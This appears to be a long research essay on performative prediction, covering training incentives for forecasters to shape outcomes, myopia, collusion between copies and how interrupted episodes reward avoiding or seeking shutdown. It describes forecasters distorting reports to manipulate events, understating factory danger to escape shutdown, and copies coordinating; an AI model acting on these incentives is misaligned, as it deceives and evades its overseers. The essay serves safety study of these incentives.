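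The predictor's loss after publication rises with each retraining, from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23 and 0.235, and approaches 0.24. Yet each retraining looks like an improvement when the developers do it. After the forecast of 0, the event happens 20% of the time, and on those outcomes a forecast of 0.2 would have had a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.20. But when the newspaper publishes 0.2, the event's probability rises to 30% and the loss to 0.22.

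A search that publishes different forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest resulting loss instead ends at 0. That forecast is wrong, since the event still happens 20% of the time, but its loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. The honest forecast of 0.4 has a loss of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

The result is this extreme because the influence is strong. If f(p) were 0.32 + 0.2p, the honest forecast would still be 0.4, but the search would stop at about 0.367. The event would then have a 39.3% chance of happening, and the loss would be less than 0.001 below that of the honest forecast.

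### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named these two endpoints in *Performative Prediction*. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment produces. For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, and the optimal forecast is the score-maximizing report.

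The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every ten points added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 72.2%, and the optimal forecast is 75%, which makes the chance 72.5%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

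Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data do not react too strongly to the model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, this means that a change in the forecast must change the event's probability by a smaller amount. They also give a case in which no forecast matches the probability that results from it, because the event is certain after any forecast below 50% and impossible after any forecast of 50% or higher. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

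When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches. For the newspaper's bank, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to the honest forecast of 10%, and retraining from any forecast above 60% leads to the honest forecast of 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues count this in favor of such methods, because the fixed point depends on an arbitrary starting forecast and nothing in the procedure favors the more predictable outcome. But the forecasts still influence depositors, so a newspaper that happened to start at 65% would end up with a real 90% chance of a bank run, even without any incentive to influence the outcome.

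Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a new model's loss after deployment into its loss on current data and the change in that loss once the data react to the model. They call lowering the first part learning and lowering the second part steering. In the worked example, changing the prediction from 0.4 to 0 does worse as learning, because it raises the loss on current outcomes from 0.24 to 0.40. The public's reaction then lowers the loss by 0.20, which more than offsets the increase.

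How much a firm can gain by steering people's behavior depends on its performative power, the extent to which its predictions can change that behavior. A firm with no performative power has to take behavior as given, much as a small seller has to accept the market price, so it can gain only by learning to predict it. The same is true of a forecaster that few people read, whatever its training procedure.

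Researchers disagree about which endpoint to aim for. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because it looks optimal on the data it produces even if deploying another model would give a lower loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that minimize the deployed loss directly. Izzo and colleagues also regard low deployed loss as the real purpose of training. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable forecast because it is honest. Their argument is stronger for a newspaper that wants informed readers, because forecasting 0 instead of the stable 0.4 would lower the loss from 0.24 to 0.20 but give readers false information.

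### Procedures that include the influence term

Izzo and colleagues deliberately add the influence term, the part of the gradient that ordinary training omits. Their algorithm begins with ordinary training, records how the data shifted after each deployment, and uses those shifts to estimate the term. In one of their examples, ordinary gradient training converges to a parameter twice as large as the optimal one, while their method finds the optimum.

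Other procedures include the term without anyone estimating it. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. If π(p | θ) is the probability that the network gives the forecast *p*, and *r* is the reward, the basic method changes the parameters on average in the direction

E[r ∇ ln π(p | θ)]

This equals the gradient of the expected reward, including any part of the reward that came from changing the outcome. Suppose the network in the worked example forecasts 0.3 for some events and 0.5 for others, and the newspaper publishes all the forecasts. The average losses are 0.23 and 0.25, so reinforcement learning makes 0.3 more likely. Supervised training on the same forecasts and outcomes would move each forecast toward the observed frequency of its events, raising the 0.3 toward 0.35 and lowering the 0.5 toward 0.45.

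Reinforcement learning rewards influence on outcomes only if the network's answers affect those outcomes. If the network were forecasting past events that had happened 40% of the time, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 would each have an average Brier loss of 0.25, while the honest forecast of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.24. Reinforcement learning would then lead to the honest forecast as well.

Evolutionary search makes random changes to the parameters and keeps the variants with the lowest loss, so it too rewards influence if it tests each variant on outcomes that variant has affected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review related methods. Some compare small changes to the current model, while others search the whole range of models because the deployed loss can have several low points. The bank's score had a small peak near a forecast of 3% and its maximum at 100%, so a search that started near zero and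 took only small steps would stop near 3%.

Choosing between checkpoints can also reward influence, though less obviously. Suppose the developers train only on past banks, and two saved versions of the network happen to forecast 0.4 and 0.3 for an event like the one in the example. The developers publish each version's forecasts for a while and keep the version with the lower error. They keep the 0.3 version, whose error is 0.23 rather than 0.24, although its forecasts are further from the event's probability after publication. This selection rewards influence even though no gradient contained an influence term.

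Noise limits this effect. The developers would need about 1,800 independent questions for each version for the difference of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error. With fewer questions, the choice between versions is mostly luck, although a slight bias can still add up over many rounds of selection. Comparing the versions on outcomes that neither could have affected removes the bias. Customers apply the same kind of selection when they choose between rival forecasters by their published records. So does meta-learning, in which one training process tunes another, and Krueger and colleagues have tested it in experiments. A formal guarantee that training never depends on the consequences of predictions must also rule out these outer loops.

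### Language models trained on scoring rules

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on proper scoring rules. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. They tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its success rate) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

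The correct answers were fixed in advance, so the model could not influence the world through them. But the model was forecasting whether its own answer was right, which it controlled completely. With the Brier loss alone, it could have scored perfectly by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The extra point for a correct answer prevents this. If an answer has a chance *c* of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

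The logarithmic loss would not have worked in the same role. A deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence earns zero, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would do worse than the deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper rule can be combined safely with a large enough bonus for correctness. The designer has to know which outcome is good, as with the bonus for the bank's survival, but that is easy for quiz answers. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

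*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to forecast world events, using the negative Brier loss as the reward. The model trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and 100,000 synthetic questions. On 1,265 test questions, a combination of seven of its answers had a Brier loss of 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 model and 0.151 for the market's own prices. Its calibration error was 0.062, against 0.093 for o1. The influence term was zero because the events had already happened. The paper calls the training "online" because the model saw each question once, in date order.

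Even without influence on outcomes, the model's forecasts could become too extreme. One version of the training used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. With this division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

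Suppose, for example, that an event has a 20% chance and the model answers 0 once and 0.2 once. After the division, the answer with the lower loss gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference between them. The answer of 0 gets +1 whenever the event doesn't happen, so its average credit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though its expected loss is 0.20 and that of 0.2 is only 0.16. The division has made a proper scoring rule improper, so a model may give extreme forecasts without having learned to influence outcomes.

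Most later systems also train on events that are already decided. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated its questions from past news. *AlphaBet* (2026) sums the negative Brier loss over several forecast dates for each resolved question. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model under five strictly proper rules. The Brier-trained version had the best Brier score, while the version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. All five rules favor the same honest report, but limited training under each produced a different forecaster.

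In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier loss on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly below the 0.256 of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. Neither model could see the market price, and the question set excluded questions that were nearly settled, judging by the market. Still, always answering 50% would have given a lower loss of 0.25, so the gain was mainly in calibration. In an earlier project, the company Mantic gathered the research material before training, as it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Afifi and colleagues report that Mantic used about 10,000 questions and that the research material more than doubled the improvement from training,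 from 3 points to 7.

A model that searches the web when forecasting already resolved questions can raise its score by looking up the answer instead of predicting it. Afifi and colleagues therefore filtered every search result to remove information published after the forecast date. Questions that have not yet resolved avoid this problem, but they again make it possible for the model to influence the outcome.

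*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on such live questions. Each evening for eight days, the models forecast events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The following evening, the system looked up what had happened and updated the models with the negative Brier loss as the reward. It started with 500 questions a day and discarded those without a retrievable answer, which averaged 35.65% over five days of observation. Accuracy, Brier loss and calibration all generally improved. The outcomes came after the forecasts, so training could in principle have rewarded influence on them. But the system only stored the forecasts for scoring, so they could not affect outcomes such as the temperature in Dallas.

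Publishing the forecasts would change this less than one might expect, because Han and colleagues also used GRPO, with four answers to each question that all shared one outcome. If the model in the worked example answers 0.3 and 0.5 to the same question and the newspaper publishes the average, 0.4, the event has a 40% chance. Both answers then have an expected loss of 0.25, so neither gets more credit. With a separate outcome for each answer, 0.3 would have had the lower expected loss. Testing checkpoints on shared outcomes has a similar effect, and Han and colleagues compared all nine of theirs on the same 500 questions on the same day.

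This protection comes from comparing each reward with the group's average, which developers usually choose to do for other reasons. Turtel and colleagues' best model used a different method, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the usual reward. If all the answers to a published question were 0.1, the event's chance would be 25% and each answer's expected loss 0.21. No answer would earn credit relative to the group's average, but each would earn 0.03 relative to a learned estimate of 0.24 for the loss, and training would make low forecasts more common.

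## Scoring each question separately, and what this leaves open

A forecaster that answers a new question every day can influence later questions as well as the current one. If Monday's forecast alarms depositors, Tuesday's question may become easier or harder to answer. Whether training rewards influencing later questions depends on whether their scores count toward Monday's answer.

### One score or the sum of many

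Number the questions in order and write sₖ for the score on question *k*. Training gives the answer to question *t* a credit of

credit(t) = Σₖ w(t, k) sₖ

where w(t, k) is the weight of the score on question *k*. In episodic scoring, w(t, t) is one and every other weight is zero, so each answer gets credit only for its own question. A procedure that maximizes the sum of the scores gives a weight of one to the answer's own score and to every later one. Reinforcement learning often uses something in between, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next score then has a weight of γ, the one after that γ², and so on. Setting γ to zero gives episodic scoring.

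Suppose that on Monday the newspaper asks whether the bank's quarterly accounts will show a loss. The accounts are already at the printer, so no forecast can change them, and the chance of a loss is 40%. On Tuesday the newspaper asks whether there will be a run by the weekend, but it does not publish this second forecast. The chance of a run is 50%, but if Monday's published forecast was 60% or higher, worried depositors raise it to 95%. The table shows the expected Brier losses if the forecaster answers honestly on Tuesday.

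| Monday's forecast | Monday's loss | Chance of a run | Tuesday's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.24 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.3275 |

The 60% forecast raises Monday's loss by 0.04, but it makes Tuesday's question so much easier that the total loss falls by about 0.16. Training on the sum therefore rewards the false forecast. Episodic scoring counts only Monday's loss when scoring Monday's forecast, so it rewards the honest forecast.

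Discounting removes the incentive to give a false forecast only if it is heavy enough. Here the false forecast raises the total score whenever the 0.04 it loses is less than γ × 0.2025, so the incentive remains for any γ above about 0.2. With a smaller loss or a larger gain, the incentive would remain at a lower γ, so only γ = 0 removes it in every case. A summed score also depends on how many questions the forecaster answers, which can give it an incentive to stay switched on or to be stopped.

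### When separate scoring removes the incentive

Episodic scoring removes every reward for influence only if three conditions hold:

- no credit passes from one episode to another;
- questions do not overlap in time;
- the answer cannot affect the outcome of its own question.

An answer in one episode can get credit for scores in another, even when the loss function depends only on the current question. For example, a developer who keeps whichever version of a network scored best over a month is judging Monday's answers partly by Tuesday's scores.

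Questions are harder to score separately when they overlap. Suppose the forecaster said on Monday that a run by Friday was 90% likely, and on Wednesday the newspaper asks whether the bank will close a branch. An answer that is 20 percentage points too high adds 0.04 to the expected loss on Wednesday's question, but it frightens depositors and raises the chance of a run from 90% to 99%. The expected loss on Monday's forecast then falls from 0.09 to 0.018. If the software applies Friday's score to everything the forecaster did between Monday and Friday, it rewards the exaggeration.

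Tying each score to a single answer avoids this, but it may not determine what the network learns. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a predictor that aims for the best expected score when it answers from one whose goal is for its answers to turn out accurate. The second would use a later opportunity to make an earlier forecast come true. Training on records of past events offers no such opportunities, so both predictors would do equally well in it.

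Rubi and Johannes also consider a system that cares only about a short span of time, however many questions fall within it. If the system cares about unresolved forecasts, it can gain immediately by changing their prospects. If it cares only about forecasts that resolve within the span, the span must be too short for any manipulation to work, so the system can only handle questions that resolve almost immediately. They are not optimistic about using this approach for safe predictions.

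The condition about the question's own outcome is independent of the other two. A forecaster that only ever answers one question has no later scores to gain and no overlapping questions. But if the newspaper publishes its forecast of the bank run, forecasting a run with certainty still has a higher expected score than the honest 90%. Conversely, the forecaster in the two-question example could not affect the bank's accounts, but training on the sum still rewarded a false forecast about them.

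Rubi and Johannes suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts within a single episode may be fairly benign. If people hear that their plans will end badly, they can change their plans, so a forecast that stays accurate after publication will tend to describe something they accept. But they point out an exception. Selling shares can be sensible for each investor who expects a crash, even though the selling causes it. The bank's depositors are in the same position if they expect a run.

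### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores how a system built for accuracy could interfere with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes two problems from the story. First, the system's answers shape events, so stocks move in whichever direction it predicts. Second, the system nudges the world towards being easier to predict.

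An engineer in the story argues that the system's answer and the observation it expects are not separate events. If so, the probability of an observation, given that the system predicts it, is the probability of an event given itself, which must be one. Any forecast could then look correct to the system once it took the forecast into account.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Maxwell (2019) objects that the system can't know its answer before it has finished working it out. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but it would not treat that machine as itself. Maxwell compares the system to a neuroscience student, who has a brain but still has to learn from observation how brains work.

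In the comments, Evan Hubinger replied that training favors simple networks. A network that models itself would have to store the same information twice, once to make its predictions and again in its model of the world. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both and so identify itself with the predictor it models. Maxwell answered that a network can reuse machinery without recognizing itself, just as a person can expect all staplers to work alike without thinking they are one stapler.

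This dispute matters for whether a network would deliberately search for self-fulfilling forecasts, but such forecasts can also arise without any search. Demski described a person who often asks the system what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. The person becomes slightly more predictable, the system learns the new pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. Eventually a stable routine forms without either of them searching for it. This resembles the repeated retraining that moved the bank forecast to 10% or 90%, and it can happen even if each answer gets credit only for its own question.

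Ordinary training, however, tends to work against distorting a forecast to make tomorrow's questions easier. Suppose some of the network's parameters push Monday's forecast up to 60%, which makes a run more likely, while others produce Tuesday's forecast that a run is coming. The gradient of Monday's loss weakens the parameters that caused Monday's error. The gradient of Tuesday's loss strengthens those that predicted the run, but not those that made it likely. Over many rounds, the distortion should therefore fade.

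There are two exceptions. The same parameters might happen to do both jobs, and then the gain on Tuesday could outweigh the penalty on Monday. A network might also contain a single planner that produces all its answers, so success on any question would strengthen the whole planner. Such a planner could have goals that extend beyond the current question, even though the training signal does not.

### An outer loop around short-sighted learners

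In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that train only on their current score ignore the effects of their answers on later data. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its performance. They were concerned that changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss stayed the same.

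In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. The best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, it also lowers the expected squared error at the next step by 1.

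In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to defect. If it cooperated, it had responded to the effect on its later rewards.

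With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At fixed intervals, an outer loop ranked the learners by their results on the most recent step alone, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners now often failed both tests. Short intervals also made failure more likely, because selection happened more often.

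An outer loop that compares learners after many steps can favor cooperation because it earns more in the long run. But this doesn't explain why some learners also failed when the loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was picking up a correlation between a learner's current policy and the situation its past actions had created. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once, then −0.5 on each later step if it keeps defecting. A steady cooperator earns 0 on each step, so it looks better than a steady defector at most comparisons.

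They checked the two explanations separately. When they replaced the outer loop with a reinforcement learning method that maximized total reward, cooperation appeared only if the total covered more than one step. To test the correlation alone, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates each action's reward from experience. The agent took a random action 10% of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5.

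In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time. In the examples of these failed runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and the behavior persisted in much longer runs. However, the agent always learned to defect unless it was given a special starting point, in which it had one artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point, and its previous move was set to cooperation.

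These tests are deliberately small. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma has a single adjustable number, so a learner can easily find cooperation by chance. In a large network, the strategy that improves later data might be too hard to find. The tests still show that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small network learned to predict which article each user would click. With population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those using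 population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

The simulation's design guaranteed some change, so the relevant evidence is the difference the outer loop made. The pattern held when the mix of users started roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

More recent work, such as *FutureWorld*, trains predictors on daily live questions. This produces the sequence of episodes an outer loop would need, but *FutureWorld*'s forecasts are unpublished, so they can't make later questions easier in this way.

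### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through the copies of the environment, changing copies after each step. An agent that cooperates still loses half a point, but the agent that arrives next gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, the outer loop makes its selection before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

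In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with a comparison after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping also kept the Q-learning agents from ever cooperating more than half the time.

The remedy failed in the news simulation. It had little effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies become different from each other. Once one audience prefers sports and another prefers politics, a recommender that learned to predict the first will do badly with the second.

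Context swapping works by giving the benefits of influence to competitors. The same thing happens without rotation when rival forecasters answer questions about the same world. If one newspaper's forecaster accepts a lower score on Monday to make Tuesday's bank run easier to predict, every other forecaster gets an easier question too. An outer loop that compares them on the same questions therefore gives the first forecaster no advantage. This protection disappears if each forecaster has its own audience and questions, as a personal assistant might.

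Even when training removes a predictor's incentive to influence later data, the predictor may still influence it. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing this incentive to adding one to keep people as they are, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Copies that reason alike

Training each answer on its own score might still produce a network that doesn't reason about each question separately. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, using the example of a button that gives an agent one point in the current episode and takes away ten in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, because the penalty falls on its successor.

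But the agent might expect that its predecessor reasoned the same way. If it decides to press, it should then suspect that its predecessor also pressed and left it with a ten-point penalty. Let *c* be the probability that the two made the same choice. The agent expects 1 − 10c points if it presses and −10(1 − c) if it doesn't, so pressing looks better only when *c* is below 0.55. If the copies are identical, *c* is one and pressing looks nine points worse, even though the agent cares only about its own episode.

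Superrationality, or cooperating because one expects others to reason the same way, could lead a forecaster back to the strategy that episodic scoring was meant to remove. Suppose each day's false forecast raises that day's loss by 0.04 and lowers the next day's by 0.2025, as in the two-question example. A superrational forecaster would prefer the false forecast if it thought the previous day's copy was more than about 60% likely to have made the same choice.

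*Open Problems with Myopia* gives another route, which relies on the agent not knowing which step it is on. Suppose pressing the button gives the agent one point but takes ten points from every agent after the thousandth step. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, it expects to lose more than it gains by pressing the button, so it doesn't press it.

Separate systems might also coordinate. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* sketches how several predictors, each limited to very short answers, could together spell out the design of a harmful AI that would then give them all maximum reward. The post says that whether this happens depends on how the predictors make decisions, what they gain and what precautions people take.

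A commenter on that post argued that the systems might not even need to cooperate deliberately. Suppose one system forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each tries to predict the world as it would be without its own answer. Each still has to predict the effects of the other's answer. If both answers contained the design of the same harmful AI, that AI could make prices and harvests match the forecasts. The commenter suggested that each system should instead predict a world in which every computation like its own produces no answer, but conceded that it might be hard to define which computations count as alike.

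The most direct objection is that a predictor could reason causally. Yesterday's answer is already fixed, so a false forecast today can only worsen its score, by 0.04. Another objection is that coordination requires a network that represents its score, plans to improve it and recognizes its copies. A network that just reports its estimated probabilities would have no reason to coordinate.

*Open Problems with Myopia* considers designing a "dumb decision theory" for agents that never cooperate with their copies and never doubt which step they are on. Causal reasoning meets most of these requirements, but a causal reasoner could gain by rewriting itself into an agent that cooperates. One commenter doubted that developers could control an AI's beliefs about its own situation precisely enough, and thought this control might be about as hard to achieve as alignment itself.

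Training may already discourage copies from colluding. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning on individual actions teaches reward-seeking agents to defect against their copies, if training includes similar situations. Selection between whole policies, as in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, could instead favor collusion. This difference supports scoring live forecasts one at a time, because each false forecast would then incur its 0.04 penalty whatever the other copies did.

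A forecaster trained only on past events never incurs that loss, because its answers don't affect those events. Rubi and Johannes hope that such training produces causal reasoning by default, but a capable predictor willing to coordinate with its copies would give the same answers in training as one that wasn't.

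## Interrupted episodes and the incentive to avoid or seek shutdown

Even if training scores each forecast only on its own question, an interruption can end the episode before the score arrives. The training process could then record a zero or a penalty, delete the episode, or wait for the outcome and score the answer anyway. Developers may choose among these options without much thought, but the choice determines whether avoiding shutdown, causing it, or neither would improve the forecaster's score.

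### The expected score with interruptions

Let m(p) be the chance that operators interrupt the episode after a report of *p*, and let *c* be the score that training records for an interrupted episode. Assume for now that neither the report nor the interruption affects the outcome, and that an interruption carries no news about it. If the outcome has probability *q*, the expected score is

(1 − m(p)) S(p, q) + m(p) c

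The results about predictors below follow from this formula and the definition of a proper scoring rule.

If m is the same for every report, the formula multiplies the score by a positive number and adds a constant, so honest reporting still maximizes the expected score. This holds even if operators interrupt 99% of episodes, as long as some episodes are scored in training. A counterfactual oracle relies on this case, because a random erasure event determines whether its answer is scored.

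*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a similar result for agents. If an agent gets a fixed reward whenever some event happens, and can't affect the chance of that event, it acts as if the event were impossible. For example, an agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. A predictor that can't affect its chance of interruption should likewise forecast as if nobody would interrupt it.

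If m depends on the report, it helps to rewrite the expected score as

S(p, q) − m(p) (S(p, q) − c)

An interruption lowers the forecaster's score by S(p, q) − c on average. The forecaster therefore gains by making interruption less likely if this difference is positive and more likely if it is negative.

As with forecasts that change outcomes, a small step away from honesty costs almost nothing in accuracy but has its full effect on m. For a score of one minus the squared error, and writing m′ for the slope of m, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

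p − q = −m′(p) (S(p, q) − c) / (2(1 − m(p)))

Suppose the chance of interruption rises linearly from 10% after a forecast of 0% to 30% after a forecast of 100%, and training records a score of zero for interrupted episodes. If the event has a 50% chance of happening and the score is one minus the squared error, the forecast with the highest expected score is about 41%. If the score is minus the squared error, that forecast is about 53%.

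### The accident forecast

Suppose a forecaster estimates that a factory has a 70% chance of an accident this week. The operators take alarming forecasts as a sign of malfunction, so they shut the forecaster down with probability 0.9 after any forecast above 50%, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The factory keeps running either way. The forecaster's score is one minus the squared error, or zero if the episode is interrupted.

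An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.79 if the episode is completed, but with this forecast that happens only 10% of the time, so its overall expected score is 0.079. A forecast of 50% understates the danger and has an expected score of 0.75 if the episode is completed, which happens 90% of the time with this forecast. Its overall expected score is therefore 0.675, more than eight times that of the honest forecast.

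Subtracting one from the score of every completed episode gives the ordinary negative Brier loss. The rule is still proper, and when the risk of an accident is 70%, the forecaster now scores higher by reporting it honestly. But when the risk is 30%, the forecaster scores higher by exaggerating it so that the operators stop the episode.

| Chance of an accident | Forecast | Chance of interruption | Expected score, one minus squared error | Expected score, minus squared error |
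|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% (honest) | 0.9 | 0.079 | −0.021 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.675 | −0.225 |
| 30% | 30% (honest) | 0.1 | 0.711 | −0.189 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.9 | 0.075 | −0.025 |

A developer who checked only the dangerous weeks would conclude that the subtraction had solved the problem. The subtraction changes the incentive because it applies only to completed episodes. Subtracting one from *c* as well would restore the original difference between S and *c*, and the forecaster would understate the danger again.

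### Four ways to treat an interrupted episode

Recording a zero for each interrupted episode is the easiest option, but its effect depends on where zero falls in the range of scores. The Brier and cross-entropy losses are never negative, so a perfect forecast gets a loss of zero. A developer who trains on one of these losses and leaves interrupted episodes at a default of zero therefore makes shutdown the best possible result. The same default makes shutdown the worst possible result if the score runs from zero to one and higher is better.

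This mistake has caused problems in imitation learning, where agents learn a reward from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified a hidden bias in the reward functions then in use. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that the final state implicitly gets a reward of zero, so agents with positive rewards tend to prolong the episode and agents with negative rewards tend to end it. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for this bias. In both, the agent can continue or stop early, but every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping does badly on the first test and well on the second.

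A penalty below the lowest possible score always rewards avoiding interruption. If training records −1 for interrupted episodes and minus the squared error for completed ones, the honest 70% forecast has an expected score of −0.921, while a forecast of 50% has −0.325. Penalties can make sense for robots. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier method that gives a negative reward to actions an overseer flags as catastrophic. But a forecaster's operators may be reacting to an accurate warning, and a penalty would then teach the forecaster not to give such warnings.

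Deleting interrupted episodes is neutral for a single question, because the completed episodes still favor the honest answer, but it can reward being stopped when developers judge a forecaster by its average over many questions. Suppose half the questions are about events with a 5% chance and half about events with a 50% chance, with the same operators as before. An honest forecaster has an average Brier loss of 0.149 on its completed episodes. If it instead says 51% on the 50% questions, the operators stop it on most of them and its average loss falls to 0.068. Deleting an episode has the same effect on the average as giving it the average score of the remaining episodes, so the forecaster gains by being stopped on questions where its expected loss is above that average.

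Ordinary supervised learning doesn't reward a predictor for influencing which episodes remain, because it ignores this effect of the forecasts. Choosing between checkpoints by their average loss does reward such influence, and so does reinforcement learning that compares each score with an average over all questions.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between actions. Ignoring the discount for delay, one action is worth 1/2, and a second is worth 1/3 on average because it sometimes leads to a bad state. If operators interrupt the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and developers delete those episodes, the second action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then chooses the second action, which makes interruption more likely.

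Deleting interrupted episodes can also make an honest forecaster inaccurate if interruptions are related to the outcome. Suppose accidents happen in 30% of weeks, and before half of them the operators smell smoke and switch everything off, including data collection. Suppose also that these accidents still happen, but those weeks are left out of the training data. Accidents then make up about 18% of the recorded weeks, and the forecaster will learn to predict 18%.

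The remaining option is to score the answer anyway once the outcome is known. An interrupted episode then has the same expected score as a completed one, so the total is

(1 − m(p)) S(p, q) + m(p) S(p, q) = S(p, q)

If the developers still score the answer after a shutdown, the expected score doesn't depend on the chance of interruption, so the predictor has no incentive to avoid or seek shutdown. This works for every proper rule, and the developers don't need to know *q*. They do need to keep the answer and be able to observe the outcome after the shutdown.

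The interruption also must not change the outcome. If the operators shut down the factory along with the forecaster, and a stopped factory can't have an accident, the chance of an accident is 7% after a forecast above 50% and 63% after any other forecast. No forecast then matches the resulting chance of an accident, and scoring the forecast despite the interruption doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome.

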